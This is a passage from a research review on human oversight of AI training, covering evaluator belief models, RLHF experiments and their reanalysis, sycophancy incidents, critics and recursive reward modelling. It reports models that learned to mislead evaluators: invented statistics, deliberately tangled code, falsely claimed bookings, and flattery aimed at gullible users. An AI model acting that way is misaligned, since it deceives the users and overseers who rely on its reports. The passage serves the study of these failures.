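The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. The NumPy example had no ambiguity, because the values of the other runs determine the value of the unclear log. The theory therefore explains only two of the three successes. They also describe a case in which a reward that fits both the answers and the beliefs leads to worse behaviour than standard training would.

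In practice, nobody knows exactly what an evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned reward. But labels alone aren't enough to work out what the evaluator believes. Someone who approves of the hand in front of the object may want a grasp and think they see one, or may see exactly what the hand is doing and like it, and the label is the same in both cases. Lang and colleagues point to earlier work showing that software can't infer both how people make decisions and what they value without further assumptions.

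Marklund and Van Roy's method separates rewards from mistaken forecasts by assuming that a forecast affects only the value of a clip's final situation. But an evaluator's belief about something the camera missed can concern any moment in the clip.

### Beliefs about features

A person is also unlikely to hold a probability for every possible sequence of events in a run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, meaning the qualities that a person cares about, such as whether the hand holds the ball or whether a program is secure. The true value of a run is

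true value = Σ (how strongly each feature is present) × (value of that feature)

and the evaluator's score is

score = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present) × (value of that feature)

The feature values are the same in both formulas. Given the evaluator's beliefs, the software can calculate the feature values from the scores and apply them to what really happened. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume that evaluators give scores instead of comparing pairs.

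In one example, an evaluator judges code written by an AI agent. One of the programs works but has a security hole, which the evaluator misses. If the evaluator doesn't notice a hole in any other program either, the scores contain no information about how a hole should affect a program's score. The reward model could even learn to give programs with security holes higher scores.

The remedy is to add a program with a hole that the evaluator notices. Suppose they give 10 to the program whose hole they missed and 2 to an otherwise similar one whose hole they spotted. The software can then calculate that a hole lowers a program's value by 8 and correct the first program's value to 2, even though the evaluator is still wrong about it.

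This works whenever the evaluator's beliefs about the examples cover enough combinations of features to reconstruct those of every possible run. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity, and they prove that such coverage is enough to make it complete. The result suggests choosing examples so that evaluators see some outputs in which the important faults are obvious to them, though they don't have to judge every output correctly. The software still needs information about which faults they noticed and which they missed, as well as an accurate account of the features in every output. In the code example, that account must include a security hole that a human reviewer overlooked.

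Lang and Forré also built a small example inspired by the robot hand. A hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button in one of them. The evaluator watches from below, so they can tell which column the hand is in but not always which row. The software starts with the information that only pressing can earn a reward, and has to learn where it does.

If the software can give pressing a different value in every layout of hand and button, some ambiguity remains. It could reward pressing in one layout and penalise it in the mirror image, and the evaluator's scores would be the same. The ambiguity disappears if the software instead assumes that rotating or reflecting the whole scene does not change its value. Some views then leave only one possible layout, which fixes the value of pressing there, and the remaining values follow one at a time. An assumption about what people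 care about can therefore make up for a missing camera angle, if the assumption is true.

Since nobody can list all the features a person uses, Lang and Forré also ask whether an approximate belief model would be enough. They show that the software can still infer the correct values with a different model if that model is complete and covers the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and evaluator's scores that the true model allows. A more flexible model is more likely to cover what the evaluator believes, but it may also leave more ambiguity about the correct values.

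To obtain such a model in practice, they suggest using the internal representations of a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Researchers have found simple linear formulas that translate these representations into features people can understand. If similar formulas could recover both the features of a run and the evaluator's beliefs about them, the foundation model could provide a covering belief model without anyone having to list the features.

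Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on evaluators' beliefs need people to specify those beliefs by hand, an approach that doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks for AI agents. The foundation model is meant to remove that need, but it would have to recognise both that the robot hand is holding nothing and that the evaluator thinks it is holding something. If it made the same mistake as the evaluator, the software would again reward the fake grasp.

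## Whether training on human approval teaches systems to mislead

The robot hand and the theorem on partial observation both support the claim that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Whether ordinary training makes systems mislead people, and by how much, is a separate question, because the incentive could exist and still have only a small effect. Most of the evidence on the size of the effect comes from language models.

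### Wrong answers that more people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a language model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the method when applied to language models. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

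In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test in a much larger set, averaging 34 tests.

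The researchers used three reward signals. For question answering, they trained the model once with a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. They trained it again with a general reward model, built from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two language models and pick the better answer. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a fixed rule. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, compared with 0.63 between people.

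The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The researchers had trained a larger group and dropped the people whose work was poor or careless. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output. They judged both versions on 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
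|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The researchers calculated it only from questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

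Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three cases, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones.

However, the evaluators had little chance of checking the answers properly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in three minutes would have required a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute. Even before training, the evaluators' error rate on the questions was not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The result applies to people who must rely heavily on the model's own argument, and it may not hold for people who have an hour to check an answer.

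### How the outputs misled people

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In one case the trained model invented statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within the same argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

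The wrong programs also became harder to recognise as wrong. They had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

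Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

The researchers also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify faulty code. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that others had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. A detector's success against deliberate sabotage is therefore weak evidence that it would catch misleading behaviour that nobody planned.

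### What the models could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they repeated the question-answering training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model Wen and colleagues supplied already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

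During training, the software had cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories. It judged that the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story, so it was a reasonable judge.

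The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. They could learn which arguments sounded right but couldn't check them. Because the policy mostly couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, the policy had little to learn except how to be persuasive.

An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions that the stories were incomplete.

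They then reran the training with the general reward model, giving both the reward model and the policy the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, and they had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Training on approval now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

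This rerun covers one of the three cases, and several things changed at once. Chandna and colleagues partly separated the changes by keeping the new model and prompts but removing the story from the reward model and shortening it for the policy again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story matters a great deal. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not enough to produce it with the newer model and prompts. Chandna and colleagues still attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Their experiments do not support so strong a claim, because the team never trained the old model on full stories.

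The rerun also left out the human study. A model can learn to write more convincing arguments even if its accuracy stays at chance, and only human evaluators could show whether this one had. The rerun shows that the question-answering result depends heavily on the set-up, but it doesn't measure how often people would approve the new model's mistakes.

The original researchers replied to Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design. They argued that judges in realistic human evaluation also work with shortened texts and limited information. The first author pointed out that the human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either.

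The reply is partly right, because the task-specific reward model came from the earlier judges' labels, and people who check long documents in a hurry do miss most of the text. But as Chandna and colleagues answer, the judges in that research had other information about whether an argument was correct that the reward model lacked. The reply is also a weaker justification for hiding most of the story from the policy, since a developer who wanted correct answers would at least let the model read the text.

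Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading behaviour. They disagree about whether this experiment shows what ordinary training does. Real people judged the answers, and the share of the model's mistakes they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training. But the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so the rise is a poor estimate of the effect in a well-built system.

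This criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. The software shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. The reward also depended only on passing two easy tests, so it favoured programs that do well on simple checks, whatever their other faults. This supports the claim about incentives quite directly, but a developer with a fuller set of tests might see a much smaller effect.

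### A judge that can read the whole problem

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that avoids the problem of missing text, though its judge is an AI model. The researchers trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model read each problem and the full visible solution, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

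Accuracy on new problems first rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. As it fell, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. This happened sooner with a weaker judge. Training on the correct answers themselves raised accuracy to about 77%.

The judge had all the information it needed but couldn't reliably spot wrong solutions, so the failure can occur without a hidden story or a blocked camera. At first the model earned more approval by getting better at mathematics, and only later by exploiting the judge. This suggests that it matters when training stops, but someone without the correct answers couldn't have told when to stop it.

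The result is strong evidence that the incentive to mislead exists and that it affects training with a fixed AI judge. It does not measure the effect with human evaluators, who might not be fooled by the same solutions. Kenton and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy, in which an AI critic argues against each solution.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train on ordinary users' reactions to answers, given as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji. The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

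According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, or excessive agreement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

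Before release, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is evidence that a real product can win users' approval while getting worse by its developer's own standards. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes in the same update, and published no figures on how much each contributed. Flattery also differs from lying about finished work, although a user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant has still been misled.

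In a more controlled test published by Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the company's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, known as a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers did. The researchers then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight of this reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were based on expert annotators' labels, had fixed weights.

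In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a low weight on the reward for Love reactions raised their rate by 9.7% and a higher weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Optimising too strongly for the reward also led the model to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so these endings were an easy way to earn a high score from the reward model.

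Han and colleagues measured how training on users' approval changes a working product, and they found a substantial effect on approval. But they did not measure whether users came away with false beliefs. Some users may have wanted the warmer tone, and the drop in helpfulness is a drop in another reward model's score.

Answers that exploit a reward model's errors don't always please users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the chatbot characters that Meta trained to keep people engaged. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, an unusually high figure. Yet one measure of engagement barely moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a figure above 65% as a warning. Users' behaviour exposed the error in this case, whereas early users' reactions to GPT-4o had helped to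 hide a similar one.

Users' ratings can also favour potentially harmful conversations before anyone trains a model on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI model might be undermining people's ability to form their own beliefs and make their own decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the claim about incentives, because a reward model trained on the ratings could learn to favour such answers. We can't tell from this result how extreme a model's behaviour would become after training for high ratings.

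### When the feedback comes from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Carroll is also one of the three researchers who reanalysed the question-answering experiment.

In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user really wanted to travel. In another task, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue and rewarded encouragement. The model gave sensible advice before training, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged the habit.

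Few real people would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues had some of the users in the second task give misguided feedback. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

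Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful advice, but the model scored better on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced harmful behaviour in some tasks, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

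These results show that a model can find and exploit misguided feedback even when it is rare, which makes the incentive more worrying than an average over all users would suggest. They don't measure the size of the effect in practice, because all the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. We don't know how many real people would give a good rating for a false booking confirmation, or how soon they would discover the truth.

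### Paid evaluators and users

Paid evaluators usually judge answers to someone else's questions. They follow written guidelines, and developers can train them, check their work and pay them for accuracy. Han and colleagues point out that these guidelines may not reflect what ordinary users want, and users provide far more feedback at no cost. But users are rating answers to their own questions, so they may want to hear that they are right. They also often rate an answer before they know how well it worked.

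Williams and colleagues add that a model normally has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A user's messages, by contrast, reveal beliefs, moods and weaknesses, so the model can learn a different trick for each kind of user. Paid evaluation loses this advantage if evaluators write the prompts themselves and chat with the model.

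Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement will grow during training. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that a fraction p of the model's answers agree with it. In an idealised version of training that limits how far the model can move from its starting point, the new fraction is

p′ = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

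Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and β is the strength of training. Agreement becomes more common when m₁ exceeds m₀. If every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1, a model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will rise to 2.7%, or to 17% if β is tripled. The same bias in the labels can therefore have a small or a large effect, depending on the original model and the strength of training.

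To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts that contained a mistake and used public reward models to score 64 answers per prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers, but on the other prompts it decreased.

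Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer consistent with it. An independent evaluator is less likely to make the same mistake. If the conjecture is right, it would help explain why the clearest failures in real products involve users' ratings. Researchers could test it by collecting two sets of labels on the same answers, one from the people who wrote the prompts and one from people who didn't, and training a model on each set.

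## Helping evaluators judge more accurately

### A better view

When the camera angle hides a fault, evaluators need a better view. For the simulated robot hand, adding lines that showed depth was enough, and a second camera would also have worked. But neither would show how firmly the fingers grip, or whether they drop the object just after the clip ends. A force sensor in the fingertips could measure the grip. Evaluators would still need to see the clip, because a hand pressing the object against the table would also produce a strong reading.

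Adding a second camera view in a simulator costs almost nothing, but evaluators need time to watch it. Doubling the viewing time would raise the price of 5,000 Atari labels from $36 to $72. The extra $36 is well spent if the second view corrects a false impression that most evaluators share.

A log can record events that a camera can't show, such as a failed installation, but it is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. In the example by Lang and colleagues, an agent that discards its error messages can leave the same log as an agent that never tried the installation. Separate logging software that the agent can't interfere with would prevent this, but it would still miss anything its designers hadn't thought to record.

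Evaluators can judge a program more accurately if they run it as well as read its code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people ask two anonymous language models for a program, try out both results and vote for the better one. In one example, both models' code for a photo gallery looked reasonable, but only one produced a good page when users ran it. The site shows neither program until both are ready, so that users don't favour a model for being faster.

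Zhuo and colleagues tested how well fifteen AI judges could predict about 4,700 of the votes, with and without the programs' output, such as screenshots. Thirteen of the judges agreed with people more often when they received the output. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, but that of InternVL3-78B, another model that takes images, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so more information can make a weak judge worse. The voters had seen the programs run, so some of the improvement may have come only from showing the judges what the voters saw. The study doesn't measure how much running the programs helps human evaluators, because it didn't ask people to judge the same programs without running them.

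*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested AI judges on pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one correct and the other a faulty solution by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution only 26 to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because of a bias towards the style of GPT-4's code. Being able to run code raised one judge's accuracy from 31% to 71% and another's from 38% to 72%.

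More than a quarter of those verdicts were still wrong. Running a program corrects a misreading of the code, but it reveals a fault only if the evaluator tries an input that triggers it. This is why evaluators in the 2024 experiment on misleading language models approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, even though they could run them.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

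Careful checking takes time, so a fixed budget buys fewer labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to split such a budget between careful and cheap labels. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on tasks with two possible answers, first with the cheap labels and then with the careful ones. The careful labels were correct and cost $1 each in an imaginary currency, while the cheap ones cost $0.10 each and came from a much smaller model that made mistakes.

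With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best, because that budget covered too few careful labels to teach the model the task. With about $1,000 or more, buying only careful labels was best or nearly so. Between those amounts, a mixture worked best. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and careful labels improved it further when additional cheap ones added little. The table shows the best split at five budgets, averaged over three tasks.

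| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The shares refer to the number of labels. If s is the share of cheap labels, then

number of labels = budget / (0.10 × s + 1.00 × (1 − s))

With $257 and s = 0.9, this gives about 1,350 labels. The money is split almost evenly between roughly 1,215 cheap labels ($122) and 135 careful ones ($135). At $1,025, the roughly 420 cheap labels take only 4% of the budget.

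These prices and thresholds won't carry over directly to human evaluators. A small model's mistakes may differ from those of people in a hurry, and the right balance between cheap and careful labels depends on what the model in training already knows. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad multiple-choice test after only ten careful examples, so cheap labels could add nothing. Reward models also carry a risk that was absent here, because an agent can find and exploit errors that the reward model learned from cheap labels.

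Later results on preferences also suggest that a small set of good labels can be enough to train a model well. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 labels from an existing dataset to train a small classifier, which then labelled many more pairs. Language models trained on the classifier's labels did better than models trained directly on 1,000 of the original labels, but worse than models trained on 2,500. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on 290,000 carefully selected comparisons, 1.8% of their collection. It did better than the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

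Developers can also ask evaluators a harder question, so that more effort goes into each label. When human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends asking people to pick the best of several outputs instead of the better of two. This works well for images, where the best one may be obvious at a glance. But if people have to compare clips in pairs, finding the best of eight takes seven comparisons.

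Some questions are beyond any single expert, but a specialist may still be able to rule out an answer from their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to use such labels to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose that a question has K options and that each label rules out one of the wrong ones at random. Then

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

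where q is the share of the system's answers that the experts rule out. With four options and q = 10%, the system is right 70% of the time. Each of these labels carries less information than a correct answer, so the method combines many of them with a few ordinary labels.

### Critics that point out flaws

An evaluator can read a long document or program and still overlook a mistake. An AI critic is a model that lists possible flaws for the evaluator to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw eight criticisms from a language model found about 50% more faults than those who didn't. They took only slightly longer, because they had more to write.

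To check that the faults were real, Saunders and colleagues had writers plant a flaw in some of the summaries. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid with the critic and 73% without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. But the models could sometimes identify a summary as flawed without stating what was wrong with it. The experiment also measured fault-finding, which is only part of choosing between two outputs. The researchers had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

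OpenAI then trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT learned from human preferences. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, wrote down what they had done, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

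Other contractors reviewed the programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made so few comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

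CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, the second person rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that low. The gap somewhat exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and confidently worded critiques may have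 persuaded some readers.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on labels from people who had a critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases. If every evaluator reads the same critique, they could all form the same false impression. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have pulled the ratings together, but four ratings of one paper are too few to tell.

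### Whether people and AI judge better together

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides some of the best recent evidence that people and AI can judge better together. In the study, people and an AI model checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model. The AI checker searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the 50 that gave that verdict.

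The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The only one that significantly improved average accuracy was showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and left it about the same when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but significantly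 worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people opposing arguments made little difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, but notes that critics can invent problems.

With a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain over 89.3%, because that figure came from the first round and people could take part again in later ones. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work between people and the AI still helped after this practice.

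*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually right. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

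Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy does better than either alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

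### Critiques for the reward model

Developers can also give critiques to the reward model instead of to a person. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) started with 5,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. A language model wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers appended it to the answer before training the reward model. People's choices stayed the same, so a critique could help the reward model learn why people had preferred an answer but could not correct a wrong choice.

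When labels were scarce, one good critique helped about as much as 40 ordinary comparisons. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the average accuracy of a reward model built on an untuned 35-billion-parameter model from 56% to 68% on a standard test. But a version of the same model already tuned on instructions and preferences reached 69% without critiques, and adding them lowered its score in 26 of 30 tests, which covered six critics and five sets of questions. Critiques therefore seem mostly to make up for a weaker starting model. They also add computation, because the reward model needs a new critique for every answer it scores.

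### Recursive reward modelling

If one AI system can help people judge another, developers could repeat the process with harder tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this recursive reward modelling. People first train a helper on a task they can judge unaided. The helper then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second agent helps them judge a third, and so on. For example, to train an agent that writes fantasy novels, people would first train helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. An evaluator could then use the helpers' reports to judge a novel without reading all of it.

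The plan assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues compare this to a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take extremely long to find but is quick to check. They concede that judging may be no easier when the output is only a yes or a no, but say that people can ask for an explanation and judge that. But explanations can also mislead, as the experiments on persuasive language models showed, and much real work, such as a large program, has no quick check.

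*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 graduates on sets of 64 exam questions. One group answered the questions directly. A second group saw two people's answers to a question, wrote a critique and then gave their own answer. A third group also saw two of these critiques. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% in the first group, 83% in the second and 91% in the third, and all three took around 15 minutes per question.

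But the third group drew on the work of four other people. When five people simply answered the question and voted, they were right 82% of the time, so the extra labour explains more than half of the gain. On civil service exam questions, the five-person vote and the third group differed by only one or two questions out of 64.

The researchers then replaced the human answers and critiques with those of AI models that did better than the participants. Seeing the AI's critiques usually helped, but adding a further level of critiques lowered people's accuracy in three of four tests. The researchers had also removed every question the model always got wrong, which are the questions where people most need to catch its mistakes.

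Recursive reward modelling also needs helpers that are easy enough to train and whose tasks together cover everything that matters. Leike, Krueger and colleagues warn that if no helper checks some aspect of the work, the agent may change that aspect in any direction. For example, two chapters of a novel might each be excellent and still contradict each other. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an early practical test, used a task that divides naturally. Models summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, which saved people time in labelling the higher levels. The division was fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show that people or AI systems can find a complete set of subtasks for work that divides less naturally.

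CriticGPT shows that models meant to help evaluators can themselves be hard to train. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when nobody had planted a bug, and critics trained only on such cases did much worse. The planted bugs gave people a known error to check critiques against, which they won't have for most work that is too hard to judge unaided.

The last assumption is that mistakes do not build up from one level to the next, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues leave as an open question. If each of five levels is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no level corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Leike, Krueger and colleagues suggest using several agents at each level, or training agents to look for one another's mistakes, so that later levels correct earlier ones.

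Small AI models in the exam experiment rarely made such corrections. When both answers they saw were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 1.1% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 13.6% of the time. With two more levels of critique, the figures were 1.3% and 2.7%. Both models are weak by current standards and had no special training as critics, so better models may find the right answer more often.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how well a whole chain of helpers would work, where each AI system that passes oversight then oversees a stronger one. The estimates came from four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate. The chance was between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games, one of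 which involved backdoors hidden in code, and lower still for stronger systems. The study extrapolated these figures from games between pairs of systems and did not train an actual chain.
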